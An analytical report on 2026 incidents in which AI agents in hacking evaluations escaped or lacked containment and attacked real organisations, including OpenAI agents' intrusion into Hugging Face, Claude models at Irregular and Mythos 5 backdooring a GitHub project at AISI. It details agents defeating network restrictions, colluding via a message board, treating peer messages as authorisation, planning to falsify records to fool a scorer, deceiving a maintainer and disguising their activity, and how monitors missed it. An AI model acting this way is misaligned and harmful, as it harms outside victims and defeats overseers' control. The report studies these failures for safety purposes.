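In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI got past their network restrictions, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked the agents to leave the test environment, OpenAI had meant the restrictions to hold, and the agents needed previously unknown software flaws to get past them. The event was a sandbox escape, a containment failure and a long series of out-of-scope actions, and this is much less disputable than in the Mythos Preview episode. However, OpenAI staff had looked into suspicious activity from the same test two weeks earlier and let it continue.

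### What the test asked for

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks, each built on a real flaw that developers have since fixed. Of these, 520 concern ordinary programs, 185 concern the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 concern the Linux kernel. The agent receives the program's code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The target runs on a separate system. The agent must make it execute code that an outsider should not be able to run, then retrieve a flag as proof.

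The designers wanted agents to use the assigned flaw, so another AI model reads the record of each run that captured a flag and rejects the run if the agent took a different route. Agents often took other routes, usually after finding a more powerful flaw nearby. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 120. As with the unplanned routes through SandboxEscapeBench, using a different flaw spoils the measurement but isn't a containment failure.

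OpenAI ran ExploitGym in its own research environment with the cyber safeguards off. The environment had limits that were no part of the exercise:

- **No open internet.** Agents could install software only through Artifactory, a commercial package server that OpenAI hosted internally.
- **No contact between agents.** Each agent was supposed to work alone.
- **No access to the host.** Each agent had a container, and the virtual machine around it was off limits.

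According to METR, the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI has not published the exact wording (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so it is unclear whether the instructions mentioned the network or other agents.

### From a note on a server to an intrusion

The problems began in training, before the hacking test. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't reach. It tried to make the package server fetch them, failed, and left a stray file on the server. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using a flaw in the server to reach the internet. OpenAI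 reports that an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time.

The table shows which control failed at each stage.

| Date | What happened | Control that failed | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents exchanged notes on the package server | Separation between agents | Missing, because agents shared a login and could read each other's files |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | Network restriction | Defeated |
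| 26 June | Agents gained administrator rights on the server | Access control | Defeated |
| 27 June | Staff investigated an alert and let the run continue | Incident response | Staff misjudged the activity |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the server, and staff then found the takeover | Monitoring | Nine days late |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests with a rebuilt server | Incident response | Staff had repaired the server without grasping what the agents were doing with it |
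| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Network restriction and separation between agents | The first defeated, the second still missing |
| 9 July | Agents took control of the virtual machines around their containers | Isolation from the host | Defeated |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security and OpenAI's monitoring | The first defeated, the second silent |
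| 19 July | Agents took over a research cluster at OpenAI and set off an alert | Separation of internal systems | Defeated |

The message board and the internet access were different kinds of failure. Reaching the internet was an escape because the agents had to defeat the network restriction. To leave messages for each other, they needed only the ordinary permissions they used to install software, and METR's understanding is that the server was never designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI wanted the agents isolated but had no working barrier between them, so the message board alone would have been a containment failure without an escape.

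At Hugging Face, the agents first used passwords that users had exposed online, then exploited unknown flaws. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process users' datasets, gained administrator-level access to other systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The 19 July alert came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's systems. On 20 July, the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

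OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasises that the company had tested the sandbox and that the flaws were previously unknown. This is a reasonable defence for the individual flaws, but agents had been reaching the internet through the same server since May and had taken it over in June. After the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed before one succeeded, which suggests that the repairs had closed the routes the staff knew about. The repairs had not changed the basic arrangement, in which the agents could reach a server with internet access.

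### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for open entry points. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and to get into the network. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

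OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. Once the responders knew the scan came from agents in a hacking test, they probably took it for normal behavior, because such agents are supposed to probe for weaknesses. But what the agents were scanning mattered more than where the scan came from. ExploitGym gives each agent a particular target, and neither OpenAI's research network nor its package server was a target.

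A scanning alert that might be useful in an office network is almost useless in a hacking test. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 hacking run in 100 strays from its target. If the alert goes off in every straying run but also in 90% of the others, it raises the probability of straying only from 1% to about 1.1%. An alert that responds only to traffic towards systems outside the task, and goes off in 90% of straying runs and, by mistake, in 1% of the rest, would raise the probability to about 48%.

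That can't be the whole explanation, though, because besides the scan, the responders had already seen the message board and the stepping stone, neither of which was part of the exercise. Perhaps people who expect a hacking agent to be inventive are slow to see inventiveness as a warning. A team had seen the message board in late May and the responders had seen it on 27 June, yet OpenAI says that neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders who handled the outage in July. They repaired the compromised server, and the tests resumed two days later.

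Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs. But a proper investigation could have found the server takeover eight days before the outage exposed it. It could also have prompted OpenAI to ask what its models were learning. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI thinks its training rewarded similar improvised collaboration. By July, OpenAI's agents may already have been inclined to look for a message board.

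Even on 19 July, when OpenAI did act, telling the test apart from the attack took time. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine in OpenAI's research cluster. At 17:34, agents also solved one of the hacking challenges in the intended way. Agents were completing test work and attacking the operator at the same time, so knowing that activity came from a hacking test was no reason to think it harmless.

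On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had concluded that it needed to stop. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Tasks that were impossible by accident

Most of the discussion on the message board was about tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. ExploitGym's flaws come from real software, and a flaw that crashes a program doesn't always let an attacker run code. Wang and colleagues did not have a working solution for every task, and they acknowledge that some may be impossible. SandboxEscapeBench avoids this problem because its designers confirmed that every flag was reachable.

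According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, ExploitGym's designers estimated by email that 60–70% of the tasks were solvable, which would leave roughly 270 to 360 impossible ones. But OpenAI counted only 198 tasks that its models had never answered correctly. The difference probably arises because OpenAI's version of the test accepted any correct flag, so an agent could get credit for an impossible task by exploiting some other flaw.

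These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. The origin of the main message board shows why. One agent worked out that its target discarded the output of the faulty code, so the assigned flaw could never lead to the flag. It had noticed other agents using the same package server, and it left a message there asking for ideas.

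The two training tasks in May were also impossible by accident, as was the 2024 task that led o1-preview to look for another route. *ImpossibleBench* sets impossible tasks on purpose, but OpenAI had combined such tasks with hacking agents, very large budgets and nobody watching for cheating.

An impossible task explains why an agent would look for another route, but not why it would follow that route into another company when it could have stopped and reported the problem. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that they were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. The research model had also been trained for persistence. However, only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched joined the board, so thousands with impossible tasks presumably finished without joining.

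The instructions and surrounding software also mattered. In later experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its released products. So removing the impossible tasks isn't the only change that would have made such attacks less likely.

### Agents that knew the attack was out of scope

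METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as METR could tell, neither model was a "helpful-only" version without safety training.

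More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Many recognised that they were going beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned, referring to Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

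METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. This evidence comes from a search of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it doesn't show how many of the 700 agents understood what they were doing. But the agents that wrote such things had not mistaken a real company for a simulated target.

Some agents seem to have treated approval from other agents as permission. OpenAI describes one that considered running code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, calling the message an authorisation. No operator had authorised this, and the agents on the message board had no authority to widen the test. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, which may have made such messages more persuasive.

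A few agents refused. One saw that others were taking over Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). No agent alerted a human, and METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only between three and six agents that had considered doing so.

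### Were the agents stealing the answers?

When OpenAI first disclosed the incident, it described the agents as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR's findings five weeks later made that explanation look incomplete, because the agents already knew how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had worked this out within hours of setting up the main message board.

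The agents expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained this way. They had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the check on whether an agent used the assigned flaw, and assumed that OpenAI used the same check. Most of their joint effort before the attack went into ways to make a flag look legitimate, including ways to falsify the records of their own actions. They thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, and they hoped these would show them how the scorer worked.

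METR used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Getting information about the scorer or access to it was a goal for 97 of them, and getting solutions or records of other agents' attempts was a goal for 89. Understanding the scorer was the main goal for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

The later reading is better supported, but the two readings overlap. Most agents had both motives, and a record of someone else's attempt could serve either purpose. METR also did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Forlini's report that the agents weren't after the exam's answers goes further than these figures support. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's findings, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while the company's shorter summary includes both motives.

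OpenAI's own version of the test left out the check that worried the agents, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. They attacked another company for several days, which could not have improved their score.

The agents' motive doesn't change whether containment failed, but it does affect what OpenAI needs to fix. Better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack. It also would not have made the test's results reliable, because the scorer would have accepted a flag from an agent that had never exploited anything. The motive also makes the agents' conduct look somewhat worse, since deceiving a grader goes further than looking up an answer. Forlini calls the attack an "elaborate cover up", which is fair if it means hiding the cheating from an automated scorer, but METR found that agents only rarely reasoned about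 hiding anything from people.

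## What if internet access was open, by mistake or on purpose?

The agents at OpenAI had to get past a network restriction to reach the internet. In several other incidents that became public in the summer of 2026, internet access was already open. It was open by mistake at Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for several developers, and on purpose at AISI. Agents in both places attacked strangers' systems, sometimes by similar methods. None of them had escaped a sandbox, and the open connection was a containment failure only at Irregular.

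### The connection that nobody knew about

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the company runs at least thousands of simulated attacks before a model's release, often with different settings, and typically has 48 to 72 hours to do so. Developers switch off their cyber safeguards for these tests.

Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic reported three resulting incidents on 30 July 2026 and later found a fourth, from January. The four incidents cover seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Claude worked alone in each run, unlike the agents at OpenAI.

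| Claude model | Runs | How it came to attack a real target | What it reached | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | It had been unable to abort its task | Systems of outside organisations | Not before breaking in |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It had trouble reaching the practice target and found a real company with the same name | Credentials and a production database, where it also deleted records | No |
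| Mythos 5 | 1 | It published a malicious software package on a public registry | 15 systems that ran the package, and a security company's database | No |
| Internal research model | 1 | It couldn't reach the practice target and scanned about 9,000 others | One company's internet-facing application | Yes, after concluding that the target was real |

In the Mythos 5 run, the agent did not choose its victim. A document in the fictional company's files told new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. The agent reasoned that if it published a package under that name, the company's computers would install it. To publish the package, it needed an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The account required an email address, and getting one required a phone number. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the agent tried to buy a number by using credentials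 for payment processors and looking for cryptocurrency. It then found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner that installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent used credentials from the scanner to get into the company's database. Anthropic says the agent didn't know the company existed when it published the package.

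Only the research model stopped because its target was real, and it may have done so by chance. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking most of the time. This weakens the hopeful remark in the company's first report that the newest of the three models had behaved best. The Opus 4.6 run raises a different problem, which is that an agent can't easily abandon a bad task if the test gives it no way to quit.

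### A fictional company with a real address

The Opus 4.7 runs used a scenario that Irregular had built to test whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company steal data from a production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that such a name doesn't belong to a real business or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain with the same name.

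The mistake would have been harmless in a sealed network, where the testers' own directory controls where each name leads. An agent that looked up the company there would have found the practice target or nothing. With the connection open, the same lookup led to the website of a real organisation with real weaknesses. Opus 4.7 assumed that this organisation was in scope because it was reachable from the exercise network and shared the name of the company the model had been told to attack.

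Irregular points out that its instructions also gave the internal addresses where the model should find the target, and that nobody told the models to attack the real domain. Anthropic says that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both statements can be true, because giving an agent the target's address is different from forbidding it to look elsewhere. Several agents did look elsewhere when the practice target proved hard to reach.

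A simple rule such as "Attack only this company" might not have helped either, because it would have covered the real company as well as the invented one. Only a rule written in terms of network addresses could have separated them. Checking once that a name is fictional isn't enough, because someone can register it as a domain before the next run.

The shared name explains only part of what happened. Irregular says that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that its customers' later disclosures concern the same underlying problem. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents came from three different scenarios and only the Opus 4.7 runs involved a shared name. Mythos 5 and the research model reached strangers without one, but every incident involved an open internet connection.

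### OpenAI's and Meta's models at Irregular

The same fault affected models from two other developers. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular notified it on 29 July of an incident separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had also been told that they had no internet access. In one test, a model attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. The model appeared to exploit a basic weakness, and also found and used credentials to operate the site.

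Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it broke into the victim's internal systems and changed them. *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (SiliconANGLE) adds that the sandbox was supposed to isolate the model from the web. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) rightly contrasts the case with the Hugging Face attack.

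Irregular argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any model's abilities or behaviour, because the real site lacked several common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. This argument is fair about ability but less convincing about behaviour. Being able to break into a site doesn't explain why a model tried, and Irregular says that the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation.

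The incidents were rare. Irregular puts them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But these figures don't show how often an agent will attack outsiders when it has an open connection and can't reach its practice target. An agent that finds the target has no reason to look elsewhere, so including many easy or well-built tests can make the overall rate look low.

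### Was it an escape?

Irregular said the events weren't a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", in a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It told Reuters the same about the Meta case, according to CyberInsider's *Meta says AI model hacked third party company during cyber testing*. The developers preferred the term "misconfiguration".

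Irregular is right that this was not an escape, because any ordinary request from those machines would have reached the internet. The agents did defeat the security of the organisations they attacked, but those organisations were not part of the sandbox.

Leaving internet access open was still a containment failure. OpenAI says that the tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet", and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened had the environments been isolated as intended. Irregular accepts that it made access available unintentionally. A reader who hears only that there was no escape could conclude that the containment had worked, when it was missing. Missing containment reflects hardly any better on a testing company than an escape would. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that blocking internet access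 is a matter of "basic control measures".

Calling the open connection a "misconfiguration" is accurate but may be incomplete, because Anthropic also attributes it to a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. A misconfiguration is a setting that differs from the plan, whereas a misunderstanding can mean that the two companies had different plans. Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests, and it now wants a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with its customers. Anthropic says that neither company knew the connection was open, so there is no sign that anyone had approved it. But Anthropic's prompt included a claim about Irregular's network that apparently neither company checked.

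The developers therefore share the blame. Anthropic acknowledges this, saying either company could have tested every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran. It has also withdrawn its early, confident claims about what its models believed. The withdrawal changes the assessment of the models' conduct but has no bearing on whether the connection was open.

### Internet access by design

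Mythos 5 also caused most of the trouble at AISI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the model's internet access there did not result from a fault.

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two practice networks. The agent started inside the target network on the easier one but had to break in first on the harder one. According to *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), a summary of AISI's technical report, an agent could solve both without using the internet. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, because supplying a fixed set could have given away the solution or made the models look less capable than they were.

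In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI considered unsanctioned. The most serious run was Mythos 5's, which lasted about 34 hours. The agent was trying to get into the harder network and saw signs that something there regularly contacted GitHub. It searched GitHub for projects that fitted the theme of the exercise and chose one whose maintainer had no connection with AISI. It planned to slip malicious code into the project, wait for a machine in the practice network to download it, and use that machine as a way in.

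The agent proposed a code change with a hidden back door and used a second fake account to vouch for it. It sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer, and planted instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. A suspicious GitHub user tested the code in an isolated container, and this briefly gave the agent control of the container. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and posted a supposedly independent review from the other account.

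The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Staff discovered the activity through an alert about traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. OpenAI says the agent reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code aimed at software in the practice network. The set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system used it.

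### How often each model went too far

It is better to count runs than actions, because one persistent agent can take many actions and exaggerate the difference between the models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine of the ten affected runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share of runs affected | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
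| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and Sol had been equally prone to such behaviour, there would have been only about a 1.7% chance that Mythos 5 accounted for at least nine of the ten affected runs. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which they weren't, because Sol used a token that an agent in another run had left behind, and several Mythos 5 agents found and used one another's accounts.

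A later experiment suggests that the gap between the two models is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting with an account of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60% of runs, and Sol did so in 7%. The researchers chose these conditions to draw out the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to ordinary tests, or even to AISI's original test.

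### Why AISI says no sandbox was escaped

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems. It reports that no agent tried to break out of these machines or attack AISI itself. Only a limit on internet traffic would have kept the agents from reaching outside systems, and AISI chose not to set one.

Willison (2026), a software developer, was surprised that the agents had no network sandboxing "at all" but found their attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising. The lack of sandboxing looks even odder given AISI's own account, which says the institute already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Leaving internet access open was a poor decision, but it meant there was no boundary on that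 access to fail.

The agents did get past some barriers. When GitHub's checks blocked one attempt to create an account through Tor, the agent switched to a different proxy service. But those checks were there to protect GitHub's site, not to contain AISI's agents, so getting around them was an out-of-scope action rather than a sandbox escape.

The conclusion that nothing failed has one possible exception. AISI was assessing the agents independently, and Pignati describes the runs as isolated from one another by design. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Open internet access gave every agent a place to leave messages for the others, so if AISI meant to keep the runs apart, that boundary was missing, as it was on OpenAI's package server.

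### What the instructions left out and got wrong

AISI meant the agents to attack only the practice networks. The task prompt listed those networks and named several systems as off limits, according to OpenAI, but it didn't explain what the agents could do on the open internet. AISI lists that omission among the causes. It hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

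In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) concludes from the published prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. This reasonably describes some of the actions, such as opening an account with an outside service, but it is too generous a description of the attack on the maintainer. Permission to attack certain networks doesn't extend to everyone whose software might end up on them, and no list of exclusions could name every stranger on the internet. A human tester with the same instructions would be expected to understand that.

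An explicit prohibition would probably have prevented much of the harm. In long runs, a model periodically replaces its detailed history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from just before the malicious code change and let Mythos 5 continue from it in a simulation. When they added 16 clarifications about who the maintainer was and whether the internet was real, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. The prohibition had much more effect than the clarifications, but it still failed in some runs, so it can't replace a technical limit.

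Some of the instructions were also wrong. In several runs on the harder network, the prompt listed the real entry point as out of scope, so the agent could not succeed within the rules. These runs were impossible by accident, like some of the tasks at OpenAI. The prompt also encouraged persistence. A comment under Schneier's post quotes the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". An agent that followed all of these instructions had to keep trying even though it had no permitted way to succeed.

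The faulty prompt can't explain everything, because AISI found the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions. But the error means that "open on purpose" describes only the network connection, which AISI configured as it intended. In several runs, AISI set up the task incorrectly by mistake.

### An answer key on a permitted site

Testers can also allow access to some sites and block the rest. This is safer than an open connection, but it can still go wrong. Kimi K3, the Chinese model mentioned earlier, fetched test answers from GitHub, which was on the test's list of permitted addresses.

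A filter of this kind checks a request's destination but not its purpose. GitHub hosts programming tools that an agent may legitimately need, but it can also host the solution to the agent's task. If the operators allowed the whole site, the filter worked as configured when it let the request through. It is wrong to call this an escape, because the agent had no barrier to get past.

If the operators were relying on the filter to keep the answers out of reach, they misconfigured it, and this was a containment failure. If the filter was meant only to stop the agent from contacting other sites, it worked, and the weakness was in the test's design. Either way, the operators can't tell from the score whether the model could have solved the task on its own. The agent also cheated if the rules prohibited looking up answers, but the open route alone doesn't prove that it cheated.

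### The cases compared

The table applies the four facts to these cases and, for contrast, to the agents that reached Hugging Face.

| Case | Did the operators mean a boundary to stop it? | Was the boundary in place and working? | What had the operators told the agent? | Did the task permit it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | To use only the assigned flaw | No | Sandbox escape, containment failure and out-of-scope actions |
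| Claude models attacked outsiders from Irregular's tests | Yes | No, the connection was open by mistake | That it had no internet access, with no limits on where to search | No, but the prompt didn't say so | Containment failure, and out-of-scope actions without warning |
| An OpenAI model attacked a real website from Irregular's tests | Yes | No, for the same reason | That it had no internet access | No, but it is unclear whether the prompt said so | Containment failure and out-of-scope action |
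| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a company from Irregular's tests | Yes | No, for the same reason | Probably that it had no internet access | No, but it is unclear whether the prompt said so | Containment failure and out-of-scope action |
| Agents at AISI acted against outsiders | No | Open on purpose | Which networks to attack, but not how to use the internet | No | Out-of-scope actions |
| Agents in separate AISI runs shared accounts | Apparently | No, it was missing | Unclear | Unclear | Probably a containment failure |
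| Kimi K3 fetched answers from GitHub | Unclear | The filter worked as configured | Unclear | Visiting GitHub, yes; fetching answers, unclear | Not an escape; a containment failure only if the filter was meant to protect the answers |

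## Can the model's behaviour or reasoning settle what kind of event it was?

A model's behaviour and reasoning can help show whether it acted badly, but not whether containment failed, because that depends on how the operators set up the environment and what they meant it to do. For example, Mythos 5 used malicious code against strangers in both Irregular's test and AISI's, and both times it wrote that its targets were simulated. Irregular's open connection was a mistake, but AISI had enabled internet access deliberately, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

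In early August, AISI could already say that no model had escaped its sandbox, because it knew how it had configured its own network. But according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". AISI's study of the model's conduct, published on 23 October, still left some of that question open.

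### Four beliefs about one open connection

The incidents at Irregular allow a similar comparison between four Claude models, which all had the same false information about the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) shows how differently the models described what they found.

| Claude model | What it wrote about its targets | What it said when researchers later questioned it |
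|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Usually that nothing real was at risk |
| Internal research model | They belonged to a sealed replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Usually that they weren't real, though it admitted its reasoning had been biased |
| Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | That the company was real (89% of answers) and that it had permission (75%) |
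| Early version of Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise, with no mention of a simulation | That the testers had built them (79%) or arranged for real systems to take part (21%) |

If the classification depended on what the model believed, the same kind of fault would count as a containment failure when Opus 4.7 came across it but not when Mythos 5 did.

A transcript still helps show whether containment failed, mainly through the commands and results in it. When Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, it first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, rather than for what the models believed.

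The commands also show that Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it had found during the exercise, and that the research model routed its traffic through the practice targets. Neither model seems to have defeated a barrier that was meant to hold, although both routes sound more like an escape than opening a web page does. Getting into practice machines was the task, and Anthropic had explained in July that the machines its models accessed as part of the test had live internet access.

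### How Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure of the model to behave as its developer intends). It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. The models had some grounds for this belief, given the false statement in the prompt and how realistic hacking tests usually are.

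By 31 August, Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two alignment problems, but it still couldn't say how aware the models had been that they were on the real internet. It also accepted that the set-up had contributed to their behaviour.

The September assessment went further and found biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

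Anthropic revised its view of the models but still traces the incidents to a configuration error. It now says the error exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour. The revision is fairly credible because it makes the company's product look worse, although METR has not yet completed an independent review.

Anthropic had already reported both problems when it released Mythos 5 in June. It said that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. That made July's charitable reading harder to justify.

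### Did the models have reason to know?

Anthropic first read the reasoning that the models wrote before each action. Mythos 5 described what it was seeing as part of the simulation for 72% of its actions, and didn't address whether it was real for 27%. It clearly identified signs of the real internet only three times, or about 1%. In one of these cases, it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation, partly because it took the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was staged.

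Written reasoning can leave things out, so Anthropic also tested whether the model could read the evidence correctly. It showed each tool output from the run, without context, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to be real. Anthropic did the same with the evidence the research model gathered while debating whether its internet was real. Fresh copies took 66% of that evidence as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run.

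Part of the gap between 79% and 1% may be reasonable, because the original model had received a prompt saying that there was no internet access and the fresh copies hadn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt led a model to assign a 99% probability to being in a simulation, and that each realistic output was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One such output should lower that probability to about 98%, and seven independent ones should lower it to about 44%. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The outputs weren't fully independent, because a good simulation would be realistic throughout, but the model still had plenty of reason to check whether it was in one.

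Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its internet was real, but the research model did, using about 50,000 tokens. Some of its evidence was confusing, including replies that seemed to arrive too quickly to have crossed the internet. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays. Its mistake therefore looks more forgivable than Mythos 5's, although it acted on it by breaking into a stranger's systems.

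### Would better evidence have stopped them?

To find out what the models' behaviour depended on, Anthropic returned to chosen points in the transcripts, edited the evidence and ran the models again.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the package | Nothing | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs |
| | Added signs that the system was real | Acted outside it about as often |
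| | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs |
| Research model, on seeing a real company's name | Nothing | Backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of runs |
| | Made the company look fictitious | Never backed off |
| | Wrote into its reasoning that the target was real | Always backed off |
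| Opus 4.7, after finding the real company | Nothing | Acted on the company's site in about 69% of runs |
| | Added a record showing that the business was years old | Did so in about 67% |
| | Added a notice from the site that access was not permitted | Did so in about 23%, almost always only to read |
| | Added a note to the prompt prohibiting access | Never did so |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further proof of this made no difference, but evidence that it lacked permission did. The model usually said yes when asked whether it had permission, but when Anthropic asked who had granted that permission, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. In re-runs of key moments, its reasoning questioned ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

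Mythos 5 is more troubling. With the added signs of realism, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it acted outside the sandbox about as often as before. This undermines the idea that the attack was an innocent mistake. If the model had been relying on the target being simulated, it should have become more cautious once it doubted that.

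Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and actions in AISI's case. Adding facts about the maintainer changed Mythos 5's answers but didn't stop it attacking. After about four of the 16 clarifications, it answered more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Most of the other models tested showed some gap, though its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models.

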